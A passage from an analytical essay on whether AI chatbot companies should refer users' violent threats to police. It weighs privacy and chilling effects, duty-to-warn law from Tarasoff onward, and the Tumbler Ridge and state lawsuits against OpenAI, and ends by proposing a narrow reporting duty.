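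A victim could fairly object that punishment also protects people. A court put the Palm Beach man under supervision for eight years, which gave his former girlfriend protection that a single police visit could not have. But he had harassed her directly, and prosecutors could have sought much the same conditions for the stalking alone. Even without a conviction, the police can visit a user who has done nothing outside the chat, and a court can remove guns or order the user to stay away if there is enough evidence of danger. Prosecutors will have conduct to charge as well as words if officers find the brother's gun in the user's bag outside Dana's office, but only the three sentences the user typed to a chatbot if the gun has never left the brother's house.

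## Privacy, and whether people stop confiding

Someone who reads about the Lee County arrest may decide never to tell a chatbot about a violent thought. That person loses a chance to talk about it, and people like Dana could be in more danger if talking would have calmed some of those who now keep quiet.

### What changes when someone else reads the chat

Contextual integrity is the theory that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. It explains why a doctor may describe a patient's rash to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Telling the employer violates the patient's privacy even though several people already know about the rash.

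Cheon and colleagues apply this to a referral one stage at a time. The user first types the outburst to let off steam and get a reply. When software scans it for danger, the company is using the same words for a new purpose. A reviewer may then become the first human to read them. If the company makes a referral, the police receive the words too, perhaps with the user's account details, and a prosecutor may later use them as evidence to seek the user's punishment. Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation because each step can look small beside the one before it.

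Nobody has settled the terms on which people talk to chatbots. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the company to producing replies by default is a moral choice rather than a norm they observed among users.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants' average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 out of 100. Each participant also rated how acceptable it would be for somebody to obtain their chats in 30 short scenarios. Asking for consent, anonymizing the chats and removing personal details each raised acceptability by only one to four points out of 100. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a government agency made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose, even when it was fighting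 terrorism.

This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient matters. But participants disliked most of the scenarios, rating them 38 out of 100 for appropriateness on average, and no scenario involved a threat to anyone. Someone who objects to a government agency having all their health chats might still accept the police seeing one message about a gun.

### Why confidentiality has exceptions

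One reply to the privacy objection is that professionals bound by confidentiality have never kept every secret. Therapists and doctors can disclose some threats, and in Canada even lawyers can break confidentiality to protect public safety. People who confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist can expect the same discretion, with the same exception for some threats. The message about the gun also concerns Dana, so the user's wish for secrecy cannot be the only wish that counts.

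This reply succeeds for the gun message but works less well for the outburst, because professional exceptions cover serious danger and a therapist can ask a few questions before deciding whether there is any. Therapists also have good reason to explain the exception before treatment begins, often in a form the patient signs, while a chatbot user may have to find it in a privacy policy. A company that wants to rely on the therapist's exception should explain it as plainly as a therapist would.

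### The reaction in 2025, and Altman's idea of a privilege

Many people learned of OpenAI's exception from news coverage of its August 2025 notice. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected some of the responses. Many readers feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers, who often have to write about crimes. Others expected reporting to spread beyond threats of violence. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, was more forgiving and thought OpenAI's decision was the predictable result of suing and blaming the company for what unwell users did.

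Readers had a similar argument under Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025). One said he typed all kinds of things to see how the software would respond, and called reporting them "a thought crime". Another answered that a patient could say the same to a doctor, who might still have to act. A third advised people not to write down anything that others might take for a crime. That advice is a small example of a chilling effect, but people who comment on stories about surveillance are hardly typical, and nobody knows how many readers followed it.

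Al-Sibai also thought the notice seemed to contradict Altman, who had recently called for chats to have the kind of privacy people get with "a therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". The two conflict less than they seem to, because a privilege would mainly keep chats out of court, and OpenAI could still report the gun message if the privilege had a danger exception like California's.

Such a privilege would stop an employer's lawyer from producing the outburst two years later in a dispute over the user's dismissal. That would give users one less reason to hold back, without making Dana less safe. But people who have been harmed also need evidence. Jane Doe obtained an order for her stalker's logs, which a strict privilege might have prevented. Altman's proposal could also help OpenAI, because users' chats are central evidence in several lawsuits against it.

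Erickson (2026) proposes broader protection in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* He argues that a chatbot designed to act like a personal adviser should owe its users the fiduciary duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client. It could not sell what users confide or use it in ways that harm them. It could disclose a conversation only with the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances "such as criminal investigations". That example is too broad, because criminal investigations are routine. The executive in *Heppner* faced criminal charges, so this exception might have left him no better off. An exception for serious danger would protect users better and would protect Dana just as well.

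### Did duty-to-warn laws increase homicides?

In *Tarasoff*, Justice Clark predicted that a duty to warn would lead to more violence. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in detail. States adopted these laws in different years, so Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law took effect, using data from 1981 to 2003. He allowed for national changes from year to year, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending and drug use. He also separated laws that require a warning from those that only permit one, and found no clear effect for the laws that only permit it.

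Several checks support his result. The effect was about seven percentage points larger when he left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws affect people who threaten someone they know. The laws were not generally associated with changes in car theft, robbery or manslaughter, so the result probably does not just reflect a general rise in crime. Homicides also did not start rising before the laws took effect.

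Edwards suggests several ways the laws could have this effect. Patients might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy. Therapists might turn away dangerous patients, or avoid asking questions whose answers would oblige them to act. He did not test these explanations separately, and he had no data on what anyone said in therapy.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, five extra killings for every 100 would equal half the number these patients already commit. He points out that the laws may also lead some people to avoid therapy, and those people would not be in the 10%. Even so, such a large effect is surprising, because many angry people have probably never heard of the rule and clinicians may not follow it closely.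 *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) found that clinicians in that state rarely carried out the duty in the way the law specified.

The comparison also has problems. Homicide rose and fell sharply in those years, partly because of crack cocaine, and Edwards had to combine two measures of cocaine use because neither covered the whole period. California, where the doctrine started, has had the duty since 1976, before his data begin, so it contributes nothing directly to the estimate. Economists have since shown that comparisons of this type can mislead when places adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time. The estimate may also have changed as he revised the work. A blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), gives a higher figure for an early draft.

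The study provides the least evidence about permissive laws, which most closely resemble the position of American AI companies, which may report a threat but generally do not have to. Only six of the eleven jurisdictions with permissive laws adopted them during the study period, and the resulting estimate is too imprecise to show whether such laws are harmless. Edwards gives a reason to take Clark's prediction seriously, but one study of state totals is not enough to establish it.

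Surveys of therapists are more direct but easier to bias. Edwards describes one from 1978 in which 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In another, from 1993, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits. They may also have misjudged their patients, since they can't easily notice what a patient has decided not to mention.

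### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was monitoring. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Visits fell afterwards by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had presumably raised interest in these subjects, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

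Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell by only a few per cent. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents expected to search more cautiously if they knew the government was watching what people did online.

Cheon and colleagues call this evidence analogical because it concerns government surveillance rather than reports by a chatbot company. Someone who skips a Wikipedia article about car bombs usually gives up very little, whereas a person who is furious with Dana at midnight may badly want to tell someone. That need could make them harder to deter, but they also lose more if deterred.

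### Do chatbot users hold back?

No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers told some users their chats might reach the police and compared what they typed with what other users typed. Cheon and colleagues list this question for future surveys.

Most of the related research finds that people worry about privacy and confide anyway. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 27% of participants used ChatGPT for mental health support and 47% for health advice, although on average participants doubted their chats would stay private. Most people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) took no steps to protect their privacy, and almost all shared more when the chatbot seemed empathetic. The participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), who had mental health disorders, did not discuss privacy in any detail.

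This is evidence against a large, general chilling effect, but people who have stopped using chatbots out of fear are unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot users. Many participants also may not have known about referrals. Tran and colleagues registered their survey plan four months before OpenAI's first notice. News of arrests could change people's expectations more than any privacy policy has.

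Fear of consequences affects whom people confide in. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21% turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have been left alone if his carer went into hospital. Far more, 62%, did not want to burden or worry another person. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey about using AI in a mental health crisis, 33% feared that people would judge them. A chatbot that might call the police is less appealing to people who fear the consequences of telling a professional, but people can still use it to avoid burdening a friend.

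Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of suicide. They converted the rankings into a score from −3 to +3, where a positive score means a preference for showing crisis resources or bringing in a person over continuing to talk. This preference weakened as risk rose, from an average of +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year to +0.54 among those with such thoughts and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. If people with violent thoughts feel the same way, a survey of ordinary users would underestimate how many of them would stop confiding. But the questions were about suicide, and nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds for violent thoughts.

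OpenAI could use data it already has to check whether messages about violent thoughts became rarer or vaguer after August 2025, and publish the totals without quoting anyone. A better test would be to show a plain notice about human review to a randomly chosen group of users and compare their messages with other users'.

### Who has most to lose

An average could hide large effects on a few groups. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts of stabbing a partner or harming a baby. The thoughts horrify them, and clinicians do not normally treat the thoughts as a sign that the person will act on them. Treatment usually requires describing the thoughts openly, and some people may first dare to do so with a chatbot. A police visit would seem to confirm their fear that they are dangerous.

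A woman whose husband beats her might type, "I could kill him. I know where he keeps the gun." She has named a target and a weapon, but she may be the one in danger. If officers come to the house and ask about the message, he could learn what she wrote. She may also fear losing her children. If she stops confiding in the chatbot, it cannot direct her to a shelter.

People also differ in how much they fear the police. An immigrant without legal status, or someone whom officers have injured, risks more from an unnecessary visit than the typical user. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who sought reproductive health information from chatbots. Nine participants worried about government access to their conversations, and one imagined a system noticing that a user in Texas was asking about abortion. Fifteen were comfortable or neutral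 about using chatbots this way, so fear of the authorities does not always stop people from asking.

People who stop confiding in an AI may have no other support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Referral also protects some people more than others. Women threatened by current or former partners have particular reason to want a company to act.

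### How large would the effect have to be?

Reporting could cause more violence than it prevents if it silenced enough people whom talking would have calmed. Imagine 100 users who would each attack someone if they talked to nobody. Talking to a chatbot prevents a share *t* of those attacks. Referrals prevent a share *s* of the attacks that talking did not. But once the company starts making referrals, a share *c* of the 100 users stop confiding, so the chatbot cannot calm them and the company cannot report them. Referrals then do more harm than good if *c* is greater than

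*c*\* = *s*(1 − *t*) / (*t* + *s*(1 − *t*))

The table gives this break-even share for some invented values.

| | Referrals stop 40% of remaining attacks | Referrals stop 4% | Referrals stop 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking prevents 5% of attacks | 88% | 43% | 16% |
| Talking prevents 20% of attacks | 62% | 14% | 4% |

For referrals to stop 40% of attacks, a company would need excellent detection and the police would have to stop about half of the attackers they heard about. At that rate, referral is worthwhile unless most potential attackers stop confiding. If referrals stop only 1% of attacks and talking prevents 20%, referral does no net good if one potential attacker in 25 stops confiding. The loss of these conversations therefore matters most when a company is bad at finding the dangerous cases.

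Nobody knows the true value of *t*, because experiments on anger and chatbots have not measured later violence. Suppose, in the model, that referrals stop only 1% of the remaining attacks. If talking prevents 5% of attacks, nearly everyone would have to stop confiding before referrals raised the number of attacks by 5%, the size of the rise in homicides that Edwards found. If talking prevents 20%, about 23% of these users would have to stop. A rise that large is therefore plausible only if chatbots already prevent a good deal of violence, which nobody has shown.

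The result also depends on which users stop confiding. A user who is calmly planning to kill Dana has the most reason to keep quiet and is probably the hardest to calm, so the main loss if they stop talking is the company's chance to detect them. A user who is wavering might gain much more from talking. A narrow, well-publicised rule could reassure the wavering user, although it would also remind the one planning a killing to be careful.

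The people who stop confiding could include users at risk of suicide as well as those who might hurt others. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. If fear of the police stopped 1% of them from confiding, that would be 13,500 people, most of whom had threatened nobody. If OpenAI still does not refer self-harm cases to the police, ChatGPT should tell suicidal users so during the conversation, because they are unlikely to look for the policy in a blog post.

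## Should companies have a legal duty to warn?

American AI companies can mostly decide whether to report a threat, so Dana's protection depends on policies they could change at any time. A legal duty would take away some of that choice. Whether the law should do that depends partly on what a company morally owes Dana.

### What the user's anger counts for

Suppose the user wants to hurt Dana more than they have ever wanted anything. Some utilitarians hold that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, and on a crude version of that view even this wish would count in favour of hurting her. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, argued in 1977 that preferences based on malice, sadism, envy or resentment should not count, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others. A utilitarian who did count them would still condemn killing Dana, since she would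 lose far more than the user gained.

Consent can make a difference. A boxer may want to hit an opponent who has agreed to the fight. Dana has not agreed to anything, so the user's wish, however strong, gives them no claim against her.

The user's interests in privacy and in being heard both matter, even if the user wants to hurt Dana. The user needs somewhere to say how angry they are, and a chance to explain before anyone acts on their words. Dana's interest in staying alive outweighs both interests if the danger is real, so most of the moral difficulty lies in how sure the company can be that it is.

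### Easy rescue by someone who knows very little

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. This is called the duty of easy rescue, which means that we must help someone in grave danger if we can do so with little sacrifice.

Reporting the gun message differs from Singer's easy rescue in who bears the burden. Singer's passer-by bears all of it, whereas the company makes a phone call with almost no effort and most of the harm from a referral falls on the user, who may be innocent. The company therefore has to weigh the harm to the user as well as its own trouble, as in the break-even rule for false alarms. That still favours a referral for the gun message. For the outburst, the chatbot can attempt an easy rescue by asking the user a question.

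The passer-by can also see the drowning child, while a company would have to pick out serious threats among messages from millions of users, when most messages that sound threatening are not serious. People have no duty to go looking for drowning children, but a company has less excuse for not looking, since it runs the service, profits from it and already scans chats for other reasons. That supports a moral duty to make a reasonable effort to notice serious threats, though not to have staff read every conversation.

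A company also has a stricter duty not to contribute to the harm. It contributes if its chatbot tells the user that Dana deserves to be hurt, or works out when the car park will be empty.

Some legal systems require people to carry out easy rescues. Quebec's charter of rights requires people to help anyone whose life is in peril, unless helping would endanger themselves or others. Under section 138 of Germany's criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder commits an offence if they fail to tell either the authorities or the threatened person in time. In most US states, a stranger has no legal duty to help a drowning child.

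### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

The *Tarasoff* exception depends on a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person. The American Law Institute's *Restatements*, which summarise the common law for judges, list four relationships with a dangerous person that can create a duty: parents with children, custodians with people in their custody, employers with employees, and mental health professionals with patients. Courts can add others.

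After a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory, the Supreme Court of California held in *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018) that universities have a special relationship with their students during classes. The court stressed that students depend on the university for a safe classroom and that the university has some control over it. But the victim was one of the university's own students, while Dana may never have used ChatGPT. She would need a court to base the duty on the company's relationship with the user, as in *Tarasoff*.

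Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for a narrow legal duty to warn. Lior would start with conversations that automated systems have flagged as potentially dangerous, and considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because the software flagged the account and people reviewed it. Most companies already have the systems such a duty would require.

Lior also thinks a duty to warn has an advantage over product liability, the usual approach in lawsuits about chatbots. In a product case, the two sides dispute whether a chatbot is a product and whether its design is defective, which is hard to show when nobody fully understands how the model produces its answers. In a negligence case about a failure to warn, the jury can ask what staff knew and whether they acted reasonably. Lior's example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father claims that the Gemini chatbot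 encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. A jury could decide whether that was reasonable without understanding how Gemini works.

A duty to warn is easiest to justify for a company that offers a chatbot specifically for therapy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* discusses a proposal to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to such apps and calls it legally plausible, because judges created the duty. Extending it to general-purpose chatbots would be a larger step, since most people use those for emails and homework.

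### The case against a duty

A court compares a therapist's decision with the ordinary skill of the profession. Chat reviewing is not an established profession, so a jury might have little to judge a reviewer's decision by except the fact that somebody died. Justice Mosk objected in *Tarasoff* to holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted, and his objection is stronger for chat reviewers.

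A company also has less control over the user than any of the people on the *Restatement*'s list have over those in their charge. It cannot arrange treatment or a hospital bed, and closing the account does not restrain the user. Supporters of a duty can reply that a company does not need to control a user to warn someone about them. Poddar's therapists had little control over him once he stopped attending therapy, but they could still have called Tarasoff.

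The scale of these services makes defensive reporting worse. Suppose a company would have to pay $100 million in damages if it missed an attack, but an unnecessary referral costs it only $1,000 in staff time. If we apply the same break-even formula to the company's own costs alone, it saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1 in 100,000. That was the average chance in the earlier example of ten million users, so the company would roughly break even by reporting all of them. If it reported the 100,000 users the detector flagged, it would save far more than it spent.

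These figures are invented and assume that a referral ends the company's liability. Each referral would cost the company more if users left because they felt watched. But the $100 million figure has some basis. Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge survivors join 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI* reports that a lawyer for the families plans to ask a jury for at least $1 billion in total. Any duty would therefore need some protection for a company that reviews a conversation carefully and reasonably decides not to report it. Without that protection, the company would be liable for attacks it missed, but the harm from false alarms would fall on users.

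### A duty to act on what staff know, or a duty to look

A duty based on actual knowledge would begin once someone at the company had read the gun message and judged it a serious threat. A duty to monitor would require the company to search for such messages, and would make it liable if it missed one it should have found.

A duty that applies only when a company knows of a threat is fairer to reviewers but could reward companies for not looking. A company that never scanned its chats would never know of a threat and so could never breach the duty, while the most careful companies would face the most lawsuits. The company that didn't scan might also advertise this as protecting privacy.

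American courts usually find wilful blindness only if someone believes that a particular fact is probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company may be certain that *some* of its users are dangerous without suspecting the person who threatened Dana. Lior may therefore be too optimistic in thinking that courts would refuse to excuse a company that deliberately avoided knowing.

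Lawmakers could reduce this incentive without requiring companies to scan. They could treat a detailed complaint from the target as knowledge of the threat, so a company that ignored a letter like Jane Doe's would face legal risk even if it had no detection software. They could also require companies to disclose whether they look for threats.

The law must also specify whose knowledge triggers the duty. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that investigators thought the threat credible and that executives overruled them, which OpenAI disputes. If only an executive's conclusion counted, a company could avoid the duty by having an executive overrule its investigators. It would be better for the duty to begin when a trained reviewer concludes that a threat is credible, although a company could still pressure reviewers to avoid the word "credible" in their notes.

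### Why forced scanning could weaken a prosecution

Another problem with a duty to monitor is that, in the United States, it could bring companies' scanning under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable government searches. Voluntary scanning generally falls outside the amendment, but a company that the government requires to search on its behalf can become the government's agent.

The leading example is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required private railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after major accidents, and permitted tests after some other incidents. The Supreme Court treated both kinds of test as government searches. The optional tests counted because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, encouraged them and wanted access to the results. The court still upheld the rules as reasonable, given the danger of an impaired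 crew.

A law that ordered OpenAI to scan every chat for threats and report any it found to the police would be harder to defend. OpenAI would have to search the chats of millions of people whom nobody suspected, partly to collect evidence against them. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without proper consent and given the results to police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment, but the court noted that the hospital was using the threat of prosecution to do so.

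If a court ruled the scan an unlawful search, it could exclude the gun message from the user's trial. A law meant to protect Dana might then make it harder to convict someone who planned to kill her. Lior mentions this constitutional risk only briefly, as one danger of an overly broad duty, but it is a strong reason to keep the duty narrow.

Congress already avoids this problem with child sexual abuse material. The statute requires American online services to report it when they learn of it, but expressly does not require them to search for it. Several federal appeals courts have relied on this when deciding that companies that chose to scan were not government agents. A duty to report credible threats could follow the same model.

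The argument assumes that the Constitution protects chats from the government. Courts have protected the contents of emails, but in *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court refused to protect customers' bank records. A chat is more like an email than a bank statement, although companies' broad disclosure terms could weaken the comparison. It is also less clear whether ordinary lawsuits could turn a company into a government agent, since a court would be penalising the company for missing a threat rather than ordering it to scan chats.

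In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had identified but no employee had viewed. If the same reasoning applies to chats, police who received a conversation that no employee had read might need a warrant to read it, except in an emergency.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Several lawsuits now test whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, although judges may decide them on other grounds.

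Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived being shot in the head and neck at Tumbler Ridge, first sued in British Columbia in March 2026. Her lawyers dropped that case and sued in California instead. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that they did so because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and because British Columbia's law in most cases gives nothing to relatives of wrongfully killed children. Seven plaintiffs sued in the first round, and thirty more joined them on 2 September.

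Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the April complaint as saying that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". That wording may help the families because, if OpenAI's own label mentioned planning, the company will find it harder to argue that its staff saw only violent talk. But a label chosen by software doesn't show that a reviewer thought an attack was likely.

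The September complaints allege negligence, negligent entrustment, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, a defective product, and negligent infliction of emotional distress. Negligent entrustment normally means giving something dangerous, such as a car, to someone likely to misuse it. This claim may suit the families better than one based on a duty to warn, because they can argue that OpenAI should have kept the shooter off its service whether or not it called the police. According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, the families also claim that when OpenAI shuts down an account for dangerous behaviour, it tells the user how to resume using ChatGPT.

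British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September. When the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it had hired lawyers to sue, it complained that OpenAI had failed to notify police. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the lawsuit goes further and accuses the company of negligence, aiding and abetting, and selling a defective product. The province and the local school district want compensation, including the cost of a new school. They also want a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Other companies would certainly read that order, but a judge could grant it without creating a general duty for them.

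The complaint claims that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. To win damages for the failure to report, the province would probably have to show both that OpenAI should have called and that a call would have changed the outcome. The second depends on what the police would have found eight months before the attack.

OpenAI's defence is that the account showed no credible and imminent plan when staff reviewed it in June 2025. It has also asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in Canada. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports its argument that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are all in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports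 the province's reply that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States. Both are right about where the evidence they cite is. The American records matter most for deciding whether OpenAI should have referred the account to police, and the Canadian witnesses matter most for deciding whether a referral would have worked.

No ruling on that request seems to have been reported by early December 2026. If OpenAI wins, the California court will not decide whether the company had a duty, and the families will face Canada's limits on damages.

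On 3 December they won a court order from Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to release the shooter's chat logs, with limited redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* gives 8 December as the date for unsealing them. The logs should help outsiders judge how serious the conversations looked, but they will not show what OpenAI's staff said to each other.

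OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act required secrecy. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding concerns what OpenAI proved in one dispute, so another company might still persuade another judge. But if other courts agree with her, companies will have one less legal reason not to warn someone like Dana directly.

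An earlier ruling also left the question of duty open. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue its case against OpenAI. The company had objected that the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, was already suing in another court. The judge decided only that the two lawsuits were different enough to proceed separately.

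### What the eight states claim

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Iowa's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI's conduct has aided mass shooters, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

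The states want financial penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, particularly for young users. Some of their demands have little to do with threats. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models share human values.

A state can bring a consumer protection claim without showing a special relationship, but it has to show that OpenAI misled people. If OpenAI regularly failed to report the imminent and credible risks covered by its April notice, a state could argue that the notice was deceptive. But such a claim can discourage companies from making specific promises, and it would not necessarily compensate Dana.

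The allegations are unproven, and no court seems to have ruled on them by early December. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, describe the lawsuits as an attempt to act without waiting for federal AI rules.

### Reporting laws and suspicious activity reports

A legislature could define a duty more precisely than a jury can. Niki Sharma, the attorney general who brought British Columbia's lawsuit, also asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. As Narcity describes it, her request concerns criminal responsibility. A company could be prosecuted for helping an attacker even if it had no general duty to report threats.

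Canada's closest existing law covers child sexual abuse material. Internet services must notify police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used their service to commit an offence involving this material, but they do not have to search for such offences. A broader bill, the Online Harms Act of 2024, would have regulated social media but excluded private messages, and it would have done little about a threat typed to a chatbot. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

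In the United States, Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn proposed the See Something, Say Something Online Act in 2020 and again in 2021. It would have required online services to report suspicious messages connected with serious crimes, including violent ones, to the Justice Department. A service that knew of such a message and failed to report it could have lost its usual legal immunity for what users post. Congress did not pass the bill, which predates ChatGPT.

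The senators modelled it on the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file. A bank has to report certain transactions if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve a crime. It usually has 30 days to report, may not tell the customer, and is legally protected from being sued for reporting.

One advantage of the system is that reports go to a single agency, which can connect suspicious payments at several banks. An agency that received reports from AI companies might similarly connect a user's threats on ChatGPT with their questions to Claude about Dana's address. Standard forms would also make it easier to compare companies.

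But a bank risks a penalty if it fails to report and almost nothing if it reports too much. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found in 2018 that police or other authorities followed up about 4% of the reports at a typical bank in its survey. The figure suggests that most reports have little immediate effect, although the institute has an interest in lighter rules and a report can be useful without a follow-up.

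This system would work less well for threats than for payments. A bank can report a transfer weeks later and still help investigators trace the money, but a report about Dana is useless after six o'clock. In the earlier example, a rule based on mere suspicion could lead the company to report all 100,000 flagged users to the police, of whom 90 would be future attackers. Officers would have to sort through the reports with less information than the company had. The secrecy rule would also prevent innocent users from learning of a report and correcting it.

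### Four possible rules

The table compares what four rules would mean for the sample messages. "No duty" is roughly the present position in the United States.

| Rule | The outburst | The story | The gun message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides, and may stay silent |
| Permission with published criteria | No referral without further evidence of danger | No referral | The company may refer, but does not have to |
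| Narrow duty on actual knowledge | No duty if the user's answer is reassuring | No duty | The company must refer once a reviewer finds the threat credible |
| Mandatory reporting of suspicion | Probably a report | A report if staff suspect that Dana is real | A report, among thousands of weaker ones |

Without a legal duty to warn, companies can learn from mistakes and quickly change their criteria for referring users to police. OpenAI loosened its criteria after Tumbler Ridge without waiting for a new law. But Dana has no remedy if the company decides against a referral because it would be bad publicity.

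Permission with published criteria would help the user most. A company could report only the kinds of danger it had described in advance, so the outburst would stay private even if a nervous manager wanted to report it to be safe. This rule avoids most of the pressure to report defensively, and Edwards's study of therapists gives it slight support. Its weakness is that a company could read the gun message, believe it and legally do nothing.

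Mandatory reporting of suspicion is the worst of the four options for the user, and may not be the best for Dana. It would catch some cases that a reviewer would otherwise wrongly dismiss, but it would also make the gun message harder to notice among reports about ordinary anger. Of the four, it would also give people the strongest reason to stop confiding.

The most defensible law would combine published criteria for referral with a narrow duty to warn. Companies would be barred from reporting a story or a harmless outburst to the police. But once a trained reviewer judged that a user posed a credible threat of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or place, the company would have to contact the police within hours. If it dismissed a threat after a careful review and recorded its reasons, it would not be liable merely because an attack followed. Users should be able to sue if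 staff referred them recklessly.

If the Tumbler Ridge families' allegations are true, such a duty might have applied, because the first account reportedly named a shopping mall and investigators reportedly believed the threat. OpenAI says its staff found no credible planning, in which case the duty would not have applied. The company would still have had to judge whether the threat was credible, but the law would not have allowed it to keep quiet if it believed the threat.

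The main weakness of this proposal is that it does little about companies that choose not to look for threats. Forcing them to scan is a poor solution because it carries constitutional risk and would reduce everyone's privacy. A better first step would be to require companies to disclose whether they search for threats, and to read and answer reports from people who say a user is threatening them. The second requirement could have helped Jane Doe, but it could help Dana only if she already knew she was in danger.
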